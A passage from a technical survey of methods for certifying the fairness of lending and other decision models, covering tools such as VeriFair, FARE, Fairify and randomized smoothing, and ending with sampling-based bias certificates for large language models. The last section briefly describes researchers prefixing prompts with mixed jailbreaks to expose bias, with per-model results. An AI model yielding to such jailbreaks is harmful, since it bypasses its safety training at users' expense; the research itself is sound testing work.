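Albarghouthi and colleagues required a ratio above 0.9, and FairSquare proved that the hiring program fell short. They then changed the program to give experience five times as much weight, and FairSquare proved that the new version passed.

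Packing regions with boxes gets slow as programs grow. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaces it with sampling. Its tool, VeriFair, runs the decision program on randomly generated applicants until it has enough data to decide whether the program is fair. Because VeriFair checks the results repeatedly as it samples, it uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often it checks. These are wider than ordinary intervals, which assume a sample size fixed in advance and are wrong too often if sampling can stop whenever the results look favourable.

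VeriFair's user sets the acceptable chance of a wrong answer, and Bastani and colleagues chose one in ten billion. VeriFair finished each of 39 test problems within 200 seconds, while FairSquare exceeded its 15-minute limit on four. VeriFair only needs to run the decision program, not analyse its code, so it also handled a neural network and sketch generator with about 16 million parameters. The networks in the FairSquare problems had at most two hidden units.

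VeriFair takes much longer on borderline cases. It checked whether the large network recognised sketches of dogs about as often for drawings from outside the United States as for American ones. The true ratio of the two rates was about 0.59. VeriFair needed about ten minutes when the required ratio was 0.85 and 84 hours when it was 0.60. At 0.59, it had no answer after 96 hours.

The one-in-ten-billion figure covers only bad luck in the sampling, not mistakes in the population model, which can change the result. The 39 problems paired each of 13 classifiers with three population models, and a classifier needed a ratio of at least 0.85 to pass. All 13 passed under the model that treated an applicant's features as independent, but seven failed under each of the two models that allowed features to be related. Treating features as independent leaves out the correlations that turn a permitted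 input into a proxy.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, perhaps based on census data, and require organisations to test their programs against it. This would stop a company from choosing a convenient model. But the published model would fit lending poorly, because people who apply for a particular loan differ from the population as a whole. Bastani and colleagues mention the option of running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive. The lender then needs no population model, but an unfair program could be in use for some time before the tool detects it.

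### Training with a limit on unfairness

The tools above test a finished program. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, apply the guarantee to the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ is a measure of unfairness that the user chooses, with anything above zero unacceptable. A lender might set $g$ to the approval gap minus 0.05 and $\delta$ to 0.05. The algorithm would then produce a model with a gap above five points from at most one training set in 20.

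To meet the requirement, the algorithm uses statistical tests to bound $g$ from the data. It also needs a safe fallback for when there is too little data. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues had the algorithm keep the patient's existing insulin policy until there was good evidence that a new one would not cause more episodes of low blood sugar. A lender could likewise keep its old model, though that model might also be unfair.

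A fairness experiment on Seldonian algorithms used scores from nine entrance exams to predict the university grades of 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

The probability is approximate because some of the usual tests, such as Student's *t*-test, assume that averages follow a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues also mention, avoids that assumption but gives wider bounds, so it needs more data. The result shows that the predictions did not systematically overestimate one sex's grades relative to the other's, which is closer to calibration than to equal approval rates.

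### Limiting every later classifier

Feldman and colleagues' certificate would cover every model built on the data if someone could find the best predictor of group. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) makes that predictor possible to find by simplifying the data first. A decision tree sorts applicants into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same description. A later classifier receives only that description, so it can't treat two people in the same cell differently.

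This makes the worst case easy to calculate. Suppose there are three cells. They contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 30%, 30% and 40% of group B. The most unfair classifier approves the cells where group A is over-represented, here just the first, for a gap of 20 points. In general, if cell $i$ contains a share $a_i$ of group A and $b_i$ of group B, no classifier can have a gap larger than

$$\sum_i \max(a_i - b_i,\ 0)$$

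This is the same quantity as in Feldman and colleagues' proof, since the gap always equals one minus twice the balanced error. For the two-group lender, the balanced error is 0.38, so the gap is 1 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

The true shares are unknown, so Jovanović and colleagues estimate them from a sample and add a margin for error in each cell. The certificate holds with 95% confidence, however the applicants' features are distributed and whatever type of classifier is used later.

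The researchers tested FARE on health and income data rather than loans. In one test, a classifier predicted how seriously ill patients were, with age above or below 60 as the protected attribute. It was 79.3% accurate and had a measured gap of 26.2 points between the age groups, below the certificate's upper limit of 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none exceeded the limit.

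A limit of 39 points would not reassure many regulators. FARE can get much lower limits by using fewer cells, but this discards more information. The table shows one series of runs with settings that favoured accuracy.

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| 8 | 80.2% | 8.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 20 | 81.0% | 6.2 points | 22.9 points |
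| 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

With more cells, the measured gap fell while the certified limit more than doubled. The limit rose partly because each cell contained fewer people, which made the estimate of its mix of groups less certain. More cells also give a hostile classifier more ways to treat the groups differently.

The guarantee applies only if the classifier uses nothing but the cells, a condition that would be hard to enforce at a bank. If a modeller adds the applicant's postcode back in, the certificate no longer applies.

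FARE can also certify equal opportunity by running the same calculation only on people who would repay. But a lender can see repayment only for applicants it approved, so its certificate would not cover creditworthy applicants it used to refuse.

### How sample size limits a certificate

Any certificate based on a sample needs a margin for chance, and for small groups the margin can be larger than the gap itself. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version that works for any model. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ applicants in the two groups, the true gap exceeds the measured one by more than

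$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. If the two-group lender keeps measuring a gap of 24 points, it can certify the following limits.

| Applicants in each group | Margin | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.3 points | 41.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.5 points | 29.5 points |
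| 10,000 | 1.7 points | 25.7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many applicants. A lender that measures a gap of 3 points and wants to certify that it is below 5 needs about 7,500 applicants in each group.

The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 10,000 applicants in group A but only 100 in group B, it is still 12.3 points. A lender can therefore often prove the least about the groups that most need protection, particularly if it wants separate certificates for subgroups such as older Black women. Methods designed for yes-or-no data give somewhat narrower margins, but they can't make up for a lack of applicants.

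If a lender uses the same data to choose the fairest-looking of 100 models and to certify that model, the lender has to allow for the possibility that the model looked fairest by chance. It can divide $\delta$ by 100, which raises the margin for 1,000 applicants per group from 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points.

### When the applicants change

All these margins are valid only if future applicants come from the same population as the test data. A recession, a new advertising campaign or a competitor's closure could change who applies. Suppose 5% of the applicants in each group are replaced by people unlike any in the test data. Each group's approval rate can then move by up to five points and the gap between them by up to ten, so a certified limit of 25.7 points becomes 35.7.

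Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, base their certificate on a search for the population in which a model would make the most errors, among all populations that are close enough to the original and have equal base rates across groups. They require equal base rates because demographic parity and equalized odds can then both hold, so a model's violation of either can't be justified by a difference in base rates.

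They measure closeness by Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. When only the sizes of certain categories change, from shares $p_i$ to shares $q_i$, it is

$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

In the two-group example, repayers and defaulters make up 40% and 10% of all applicants in group A, and 30% and 20% in group B. If both groups repaid 70% of the time, the shares would be 35% and 15% in each. The Hellinger distance between the original population and this one is about 0.08. The lender's overall error rate would rise from 18% to 19.5%, because its error rate differs across the four categories and their shares would change.

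Kang and colleagues consider two kinds of change. In the first, only the mix of categories changes, as in this example. In the second, the people within each category may change as well. The table gives their upper limits on the error rate for a neural network trained on the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. It compares the network with an imaginary model that has the same overall error rate but errs equally often in every category.

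| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix changes, real model | 18.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| Only the mix changes, even-handed model | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Anything may change, real model | 27.4% | 55.9% | 82.8% |
| Anything may change, even-handed model | 26.6% | 55.3% | 82.4% |

When only the mix changes, the certificate helps show whether a model is fair. An even-handed model's limit stays the same, and the real model's limit rises because the worst population contains more of the people it gets wrong. When anything may change, the two models have almost the same limits, so the certificate mostly measures how far the population could move and reveals little about whether the model is fair.

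These figures are limits on the overall error rate, not on the gap between groups. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ for every combination of group and outcome, the gaps in approval rates and error rates are also at most $\varepsilon$ in a population with equal base rates. But this requires a separate limit for each combination. The lender also has to decide how large a change to allow for, and past data can't guarantee that the next change will be no larger.

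### When the lender has to guess the group

When a lender infers race from names and addresses, its certificate covers only the inferred groups. With the 20% misclassification rate from the earlier example, the two-group lender measures a gap of 14.4 points instead of the true 24. With 10,000 applicants per group, it could certify a limit of 16.1 points, which is correct for the inferred groups but below the true gap. Collecting more data would bring the limit closer to 14.4 points without correcting the misclassification.

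A lender that knows its error rate can correct for it. With two groups of equal size and the same error rate $e$ in each, the measured gap is $1-2e$ times the true gap. Dividing 16.1 by 0.6 gives a limit of 26.9 points, which does cover the true gap. The correction fails if the errors are related to income or anything else that affects approval.

Misclassification can hide a violation from Feldman and colleagues' test, just as it can when a lender calculates the adverse impact ratio directly. It can also make the test flag a gap that is smaller than it looks. This may happen if the lender infers race partly from neighbourhood and its credit model also uses neighbourhood, because the inputs may then predict the inferred group better than the real one.

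## Certificates of equal treatment for similar individuals

A lender can be certified as fair across groups and still approve one applicant while refusing another who is almost identical. Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness rules this out by requiring that two applicants' chances of a loan differ by no more than the distance between them. Most certificates use a simpler version for yes-or-no decisions, in which people within a certain distance of each other must get the same decision.

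One way to set that distance is to give each input its own threshold. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) defines two applicants as similar if they differ on each input by no more than its threshold. A protected attribute such as race gets an unlimited threshold, so a difference in race never makes two applicants dissimilar. If every other threshold is zero, the rule becomes a flip test, in which changing only the race on an application must never change the decision.

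A model that never receives an applicant's race automatically passes the flip test, however much it relies on proxies. US lenders generally keep race out of their models, so they learn something new from a certificate only if it also lets the other inputs vary.

### The link to robustness

A classifier is robust at a point if small changes to the input don't change its output. Researchers built tools to certify robustness because tiny changes can make a neural network misclassify an input. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, reuse these tools for individual fairness. For a given applicant, the method amounts to this:

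1. Set the protected attribute to one of its possible values.
2. Check that the decision is the same as before. If it isn't, the certificate is zero.
3. Find the smallest change in the other inputs that flips the decision.
4. Repeat for every other value of the protected attribute, and take the smallest of these distances as the certificate.

Anyone closer to the applicant than this distance gets the same decision, whatever their group.

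Suppose a lender looks at income $x_1$ and debts $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves an applicant if

$$3x_1 - 4x_2 - 5g \ge 4$$

where $g$ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The penalty for group B would be illegal, but it makes the calculation easy to follow. For a linear rule, the distance to the boundary is the margin by which the applicant passes, divided by the length of the coefficient vector. Here that length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$.

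| Applicant | Margin and distance in group A | Margin and distance in group B | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income $60,000, debts $10,000 | 10, so 2 | 5, so 1 | 1 |
| Income $40,000, debts $10,000 | 4, so 0.8 | −1, refused | 0 |

The first applicant's certificate of 1 corresponds to $10,000. The nearest person who gets a different decision is a member of group B whose income is $6,000 lower and whose debts are $8,000 higher. The second applicant would get a loan in group A but not in group B, so there is no equal treatment to certify.

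These certificates are local, meaning that each covers one applicant and similar applicants. A global certificate covers every possible applicant, which is too strict for yes-or-no decisions. If a $1,000 difference in income can never change a decision, someone earning $30,000 must get the same decision as someone earning $31,000, who must get the same one as someone earning $32,000, and so on, so income can't affect the decision at all.

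A useful global certificate must therefore either use the flip test or limit differences in the score. John and colleagues allow both. In the example, suppose two applicants count as similar if their incomes and debts each differ by at most $5,000, whatever their groups. Their scores can then differ by up to 1.5 + 2 + 5 = 8.5, or by up to 3.5 without the penalty for group B.

### Exact solvers for neural networks

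Most of this work covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network is a linear rule. The network so divides the possible applicants into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear rule, and the distance calculation from the example works within each region. The difficulty is that $n$ units can produce up to $2^n$ regions.

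Yadav and colleagues use an algorithm called GeoCert, which starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards until it reaches the nearest decision boundary. They simplify the calculation by measuring the distance to the infinite plane that contains each piece of boundary. This distance is never larger than the true one, so the certificate can't overstate the model's fairness, though it may understate it. The simplification matters because they also want to prove the certificate to applicants without revealing the model.

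John and colleagues treat the global problem as a search for the two similar applicants whose scores differ most. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unfair model, and complete if it always ends with either a proof of fairness or a real example of unfairness. Their verifier for linear classifiers is sound and complete, although its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Their verifiers for two types of model with curved boundaries are sound but not complete, so they may never reach an answer.

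*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) extended global verification to trained neural networks. It uses a constraint solver on two copies of the network to search for two people who differ only in a protected attribute but get opposite decisions. If the solver finds such a pair, the network is unfair, and if it proves that no pair exists, the network is certified. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

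A standard solver couldn't finish this task even in days. Fairify splits the possible inputs into many small partitions, such as a narrow range of ages and working hours. Within one partition, many units are always inactive, so the tool can delete them without changing any decision. Most queries then took less than an hour. A developer can relax the rule, for example by treating people up to five years apart in age as similar, or check only part of the population, such as salespeople who work more than 50 hours a week.

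Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks from earlier research and from Kaggle, a website for data scientists. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify found violations in 19, reached no conclusion on six and certified none. On one network for the Adult income data, it spent about three hours on 21 of 16,000 partitions, finding unfair pairs in 15 and reaching no conclusion on the other six.

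The lack of certificates does not show that unfair treatment is common, because a single unfair pair anywhere in the input space is enough for a model to fail, and that space includes combinations of age, education and occupation that hardly exist. The failures are still useful because each gives developers a specific pair of people to examine.

### Approximations that can miss a true property

Computing interval bounds is much faster than running an exact solver. The method starts with a range for each input and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the final range is entirely on one side of the cutoff, everyone in the starting range gets the same decision.

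The ranges are often too wide, as a small network adapted from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows. The protected attribute $x_1$ runs from 0 to 8 and another input $x_2$ from −1 to 1. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1+6x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1-6x_2), \qquad y = 2 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2$$

and approves anyone with $y \ge 0$. Taken separately, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each reach 14, so the interval method puts the lowest possible $y$ at 2 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −0.8 and can't certify the network. But $h_1$ is 14 only when $x_2$ is 1, and $h_2$ is 14 only when $x_2$ is −1. The real minimum of $y$ is 0.4, so the network approves everyone and treats them all alike.

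A failed proof of this kind is therefore not evidence of unfairness. Tighter methods track how the units depend on the same inputs, which takes more computation.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) build a new model around the network that is fair by design, so they don't have to analyse the network itself. The new model makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to the inputs of each copy, and runs the original network on all of them. The share of copies that the network approves becomes the applicant's probability of approval. Two similar applicants produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their probabilities can't be far apart.

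Suppose the distance between two applicants is

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$. Yeom and Fredrikson proved that if the noise on each input follows a normal distribution with variance $1/(2\pi w_i)$, the approval probabilities of any two applicants differ by at most $d(x,y)$. This holds for every pair of applicants and every yes-or-no classifier, however erratic.

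The noise can be very large. If a regulator decided that a $1,000 difference in income should change the chance of a loan by at most one percentage point, the noise on income would need a standard deviation of about $40,000, and the model would barely use income for most applicants. If the regulator allowed five points, $8,000 would be enough.

Computing the exact probability would take infinitely many copies. With the 100,000 that Yeom and Fredrikson used, any given pair of applicants has about a 99.98% chance of staying within one percentage point of the limit.

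They tested the method on four datasets, which covered incomes, reoffending, involvement in shootings and epileptic seizures. None was about lending. With normally distributed noise, the smoothed networks were about as accurate as logistic regression or better. The largest improvement was on seizures, where logistic regression was 82.2% accurate and the network was 96.6% accurate before smoothing. With two of the three types of distance they tried, smoothing lowered that accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

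These accuracy figures come from picking the more likely outcome for each person. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that this breaks the guarantee because it brings back a cutoff. To keep the guarantee, a lender would have to approve a person with a 60% probability by something like a weighted coin toss, which few applicants would accept as fair.

*SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) relaxes the requirement in another way, by requiring individual fairness on average over applicants, which a developer can estimate from a sample. If similar people's approval probabilities differ by at most one percentage point on average, even in the worst case, then at most one applicant in ten can face a difference of ten points or more, though the guarantee does not identify which applicants those are.

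### Training a network to be fair

Verification doesn't improve a model that fails. In 2020, Ruoss and colleagues combined training with certification in a method called LCIFR. As Zhang and Sun describe it, the method learns a new description of each person that places similar people close together, then certifies that a classifier is robust around each description. Each certificate is local, meaning it covers only one person and those similar to them.

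Zhang and Sun aim for a global certificate based on the flip test. They start with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. Such a network is much easier to verify than a trained one, and Fairify took between 2 and 38 minutes to certify a starting network for each of their six datasets.

Training then has to avoid making the network depend on the protected attribute. At each step, the algorithm sometimes replaces a person's recorded attribute with a different value at random. It sets the probability of replacement so that the updates that would create this dependence cancel out on average.

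The table compares standard training with the two methods. In each cell, the first figure is the share of test cases in which flipping the protected attribute did not change the decision, and the second is accuracy.

| Dataset and attribute | Standard training | Ruoss and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 88.5%, 75.5% | 100%, 74.5% | 100%, 75.5% |
| Adult income, sex | 96.4%, 83.3% | 100%, 83.1% | 100%, 83.2% |
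| Bank marketing, age | 84.2%, 89.0% | 99.9%, 88.5% | 100%, 88.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1%, 72.5% | 100%, 66.4% | 100%, 67.8% |
| Health claims, sex | 64.1%, 80.7% | 99.1%, 80.9% | 100%, 80.7% |
| Law school, sex | 25.6%, 84.4% | 51.1%, 84.4% | 100%, 84.4% |

Zhang and Sun's method had a perfect record on all six datasets and lost almost no accuracy except on COMPAS. The figures in the table come from test cases, so they are an audit rather than a proof. The method does come with a proof, but it is weaker than one from a solver. It shows that each training step is *expected* to preserve fairness, averaged over the random replacements, whereas a lender would use one network from one training run. Running Fairify on the finished networks would have settled whether they were fair, but Zhang and Sun did not report doing so.

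The paper also doesn't compare its method with leaving the protected attribute out of the network, which would pass the flip test for every possible applicant without any special training. German Credit, the only lending dataset, is not very informative either, because the network was already 75.55% accurate before any training, about the same as after it.

### Repairing a trained network

Ma and colleagues start with a trained network that is already unfair. They choose 100 people from the training data and consider the neighbourhood of similar people around each one. They first adjust the network's earlier layers to narrow the interval bounds for these neighbourhoods. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the final layer that guarantees the same decision for everyone within a neighbourhood. They use the tighter kind of bound for this step because loose bounds would force larger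 changes than necessary.

They repaired networks for four datasets (Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS), covering nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The table gives the average share of people for whom someone similar got a different decision.

| | Before repair | After repair | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people used for the repair | 9.2% | 0% | Proof |
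| Everyone in the dataset | 10.6% | 0.4% | Measurement |
| Randomly generated people | 4.8% | 0.3% | Measurement |

The best earlier repair method left 3.0% of each dataset with unfair decisions. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. On German Credit, it fell from 72.7% to 69.7%, while the share of people who received unfair decisions fell from just under 3% to zero.

The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the 100 chosen people. The Adult dataset has 48,842 people, and for nearly all of them the evidence is a measurement rather than a proof. A lender that wants a certificate for a new applicant still has to run a verifier on that applicant.

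Ma and colleagues also tested wider definitions of similarity. On German Credit, for example, two people could count as similar if they wanted to borrow amounts within 100 of each other. In six such tests, the average share of people with unfair decisions fell from 6.7% to 0.5%. These results are more relevant to lenders than those of the flip tests, because leaving out the protected attribute would not guarantee them.

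### The choice of distance

All these methods take the distance between applicants as given, and a badly chosen distance can make a certificate almost worthless. Suppose a town has two postcodes, North and South, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in North. A lender ignores race and gives applicants a 90% chance of a loan if they live in North and a 30% chance if they live in South. It approves 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% of group A and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42% of group B. The adverse impact ratio is 0.54, far below four-fifths.

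If the distance ignores race and puts the two postcodes 0.6 apart, this lender satisfies individual fairness. Neighbours of different races have the same chance of a loan, and the chances of people in different postcodes differ by 60 percentage points, the maximum allowed at that distance.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap in approval rates between two groups under an individually fair rule can't exceed the earthmover distance between them, which is the least average distance that the members of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. They also proved that some fair rule reaches this limit if no two people are more than 1 apart. In the example, 60% of group A would have to move from North to South, so the largest possible gap is 0.6 times the distance between the postcodes.

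| Distance between the postcodes | Largest approval gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 6 points |
| 0.3 | 18 points |
| 0.6 | 36 points |
| 1 | 60 points |

An individual certificate therefore does limit the gap between groups, but whoever sets the distance also sets the limit.

The same theorem applies to the two-group lender from earlier sections. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0 if both would repay or both would default, and at distance 1 otherwise. Since 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, the largest gap allowed is 20 points. The lender has a gap of 24 points, so it must be treating some similar people differently. This distance depends only on repayment, so proxies can't affect it, but nobody can calculate it when the applications arrive.

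Even a sensible distance can permit abuse. Dwork and colleagues imagine two loan advertisements, one offering better terms to people with high credit scores and the other shown to people with low scores. The minority is 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. An advertiser that wanted to avoid minority customers could replace the low-score advertisement with an insulting one. This would drive away most of the minority and keep most other customers, without treating any two similar people differently.

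#### Answers to the objection

Dwork and colleagues argue that lenders already use a distance whenever they rely on a credit score. They want these distances to be public, so that people can criticise and improve them. That would help in the postcode example, because a published distance of 0.6 between two neighbourhoods would be hard to defend.

Yeom and Fredrikson suggest finding the smallest distance under which a given model is fair, then asking whether that distance is reasonable, because it may be easier to judge a distance than to invent one. For a linear score, this distance weights each input by the absolute value of its coefficient. The rule with the penalty for group B gives weights of 3 for income, 4 for debts and 5 for group, so belonging to group B counts as much as an extra $12,500 of debt.

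A model that used postcode instead of race would show a weight of zero on race and a large weight on postcode, and a reviewer would still have to know who lives where. For neural networks, the smallest distance is hard to compute. If any kind of distance is allowed, the smallest one is also no simpler than the model, so it does not help explain the model.

Another way to set the distances between applicants is to ask experts how similar particular pairs are and estimate the rest from their answers. Dwork and colleagues measure the accuracy of such an estimate by the largest factor $C$ by which it differs from the true distance. A certificate based on the estimate is correct to within the same factor. If $C$ is 2, two applicants whose true distance is 0.05 could differ by up to 10 percentage points in their chance of a loan, although the correct limit is 5. Some later methods ask people easier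 questions, such as which of two applicants is more like a third.

Software can also learn a distance from data, as Yurochkin and Sun did in their experiments. For text, they suggest a distance between word embeddings that ignores certain sensitive directions. But Gonen and Goldberg found that most information about gender remains after the gender direction is removed, so such a distance could still separate "nurse" from "surgeon" partly by gender. An expert's judgement of who is similar may be biased too. With either approach, approval rates still need to be checked by group.

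The most direct remedy is to change the distance until the groups are close together. Dwork and colleagues suggest treating the strongest applicants in a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest in the other group, reasoning that unequal opportunities have lowered the disadvantaged group's measured qualifications. This resembles Feldman and colleagues' repair by rank, and it might likewise count as disparate treatment, since the lender would need to know each applicant's group to determine who is similar to whom.

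## Certificates for models that read text

A certificate for a credit model can cover everyone whose income is within $5,000 of an applicant's, because income is a number. Words have no such scale, so a writer can change "he" to "she" but can't move partway from one to the other.

Trying every possible change soon becomes impossible. If ten words in a sentence each have five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions. Changing one identity word can also change what a sentence means. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a comment that complains a film is "so old". Replacing "old" with "gay" uses an identity as an insult, and a moderator could reasonably delete only the changed version.

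### Proofs about word vectors

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, avoid checking swaps one by one by working with word vectors, which are points in a continuous space. They first train vectors that put gendered words very close together. Two words at distance $d$ add this much to the training loss:

$$\alpha d \ \text{ if they are related}, \qquad \max(0,\ m-d) \ \text{ if they are not}$$

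In the income experiment, $\alpha$ was 1,000 and $m$ was 1. Two gendered words at a distance of 0.01 therefore add 10 to the loss, while two unrelated words at a distance of 0.4 add 0.6. Training cut the largest coordinate difference between "male" and "female" from 0.033 to 0.0003, and moved "boy" and "guitar" further apart. Unlike hard debiasing, which takes gender out of the neutral words, this method nearly removes the difference between the gendered words.

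Chen and colleagues then freeze the vectors and train a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to make predictions from them. They certify its prediction for a sentence as follows:

1. Let every coordinate of every word's vector vary by up to $\epsilon$, which puts a small ball (in this case box-shaped) around each word.
2. Try to prove that the prediction is the same for every combination of points in the balls.
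3. Find the largest $\epsilon$ for which the proof works.
4. Certify the sentence if this $\epsilon$ is at least $\delta$, the largest distance between words that should be interchangeable.

These certificates treat fairness as robustness, as the certificates for similar applicants do. One proof covers all the swaps, so they don't have to be checked one by one, however many there are.

The proof follows the balls through the network as zonotopes, shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions in which they extend. Unlike simple ranges, zonotopes record when two quantities vary together. If one unit outputs $5+\beta$ and another $3-\beta$, with $\beta$ anywhere from −1 to 1, adding their ranges gives 6 to 10, but adding the zonotopes gives exactly 8. The network's nonlinear functions can turn zonotopes into other shapes, so the method replaces each of these with a slightly larger zonotope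 that contains it.

For the income experiment, Chen and colleagues turned rows of the Adult data into sentences with phrases such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced". They set $\delta$ at 0.0003, enough to cover the 50 words nearest to "male" and the 50 nearest to "female". They also trained a toxicity classifier on online comments to score text for abuse or hate. They tried to certify 50 sentences for each model.

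| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Predicting income | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Detecting toxicity | 3 | 95% | 50% |

### Unfair or merely unprovable

The method is sound but not complete, so it can fail to certify a fair model. A proof fails if the model changes its prediction when a gendered word changes. It can also fail because the zonotopes have grown too large, or because the prediction changes only at a point in the ball that isn't the vector of any word. No text produces such a point, so it can't cause unfair treatment.

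Chen and colleagues count all failures together and don't know which kind explains the fall from 90% to 12%. Larger zonotopes are a plausible cause, since the excess grows with every block. They also trained the deeper model with much less dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so depth may not be the only reason.

In four of the smaller income model's five failures, the proof worked up to an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.00028, just short of the required 0.0003. Only a few words in each sentence reveal a person's sex, so a computer can also find out which failures are real by running the model on every version of the sentence. Two words with 50 options each give 2,500 versions, which is manageable for a model this small.

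The certificates also do not cover every gendered word. The sentences give a person's family relationship as well as their sex, and "husband" and "wife" ended up 0.0006 apart, twice the required distance. A certificate at 0.0003 covers a change from "male" to "female", but not if "husband" also changes to "wife". The proven distance was large enough to cover both changes in roughly 40 of the 50 sentences.

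Leaving out all gendered terms lowered accuracy to 82–83%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. But if swapping "male" and "female" doesn't change the smaller model's prediction in 90% of sentences, information about a person's sex can't improve its accuracy on those sentences. Most of its extra accuracy probably comes from something else, such as the different pre-training.

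The models are also tiny, with only eight numbers per word. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a 2018 model, because it was already too large to verify.

### Why the toxicity certificate is not about equal treatment

The toxicity certificate is meant to show that a user can't escape detection by replacing one abusive word with another. This is useful for a moderator, but it doesn't compare groups. A classifier that flagged every comment for deletion would still be certified on every sentence.

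A certificate can guarantee that the classifier makes a mistake. The toxic terms in the experiment included "gay", so a certificate may mean that a comment gets the same verdict whether it contains that word or an insult. The 50 words nearest to one insult included "shy" and "mother". If the classifier flags a comment containing that insult and the comment has a certificate, the classifier must also flag the comment when "shy" replaces the insult.

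Training can also change the share of certified sentences without changing accuracy. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a toxicity model on extra copies of toxic comments with many words replaced by synonyms. The share of certified sentences rose from 0% to 44%, while accuracy stayed at 91%.

### Certificates by sampling

Proofs of this kind are not feasible for large language models, because the proofs lose precision as models grow and require the model's weights, which many companies keep private. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, instead bound the probability of bias by testing random prompts. They start with a set of prompts that differ only in an identity word, and exclude questions whose answer should depend on that word, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. They add the same random prefix to each prompt, collect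 the answers and use a bias detector to compare them. They repeat this 50 times with new prefixes.

If the answers are biased with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no bias in 50 independent trials is $(1-p)^{50}$. This chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

Fifty clean trials therefore rule out only rates above about 5.8%, with 95% confidence. A single biased result would raise the limit to 9.1%. A developer needs 299 clean trials to certify a rate below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to certify one below 0.1%. Chaudhary and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider and puts the limit at 7.1% after 50 clean trials.

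They tested models from 2023 and 2024 with several kinds of prefix, including random strings of word fragments and mixtures of jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the share of unbiased results for 250 sets of prompts about men and women in various professions. The last two columns give the average lower and upper bounds.

| Model | No prefix | Random prefixes | Mixed jailbreaks |
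|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

Sampling revealed bias that a fixed test missed. GPT-4 gave unbiased results 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak in its original form, but less often with the mixtures.

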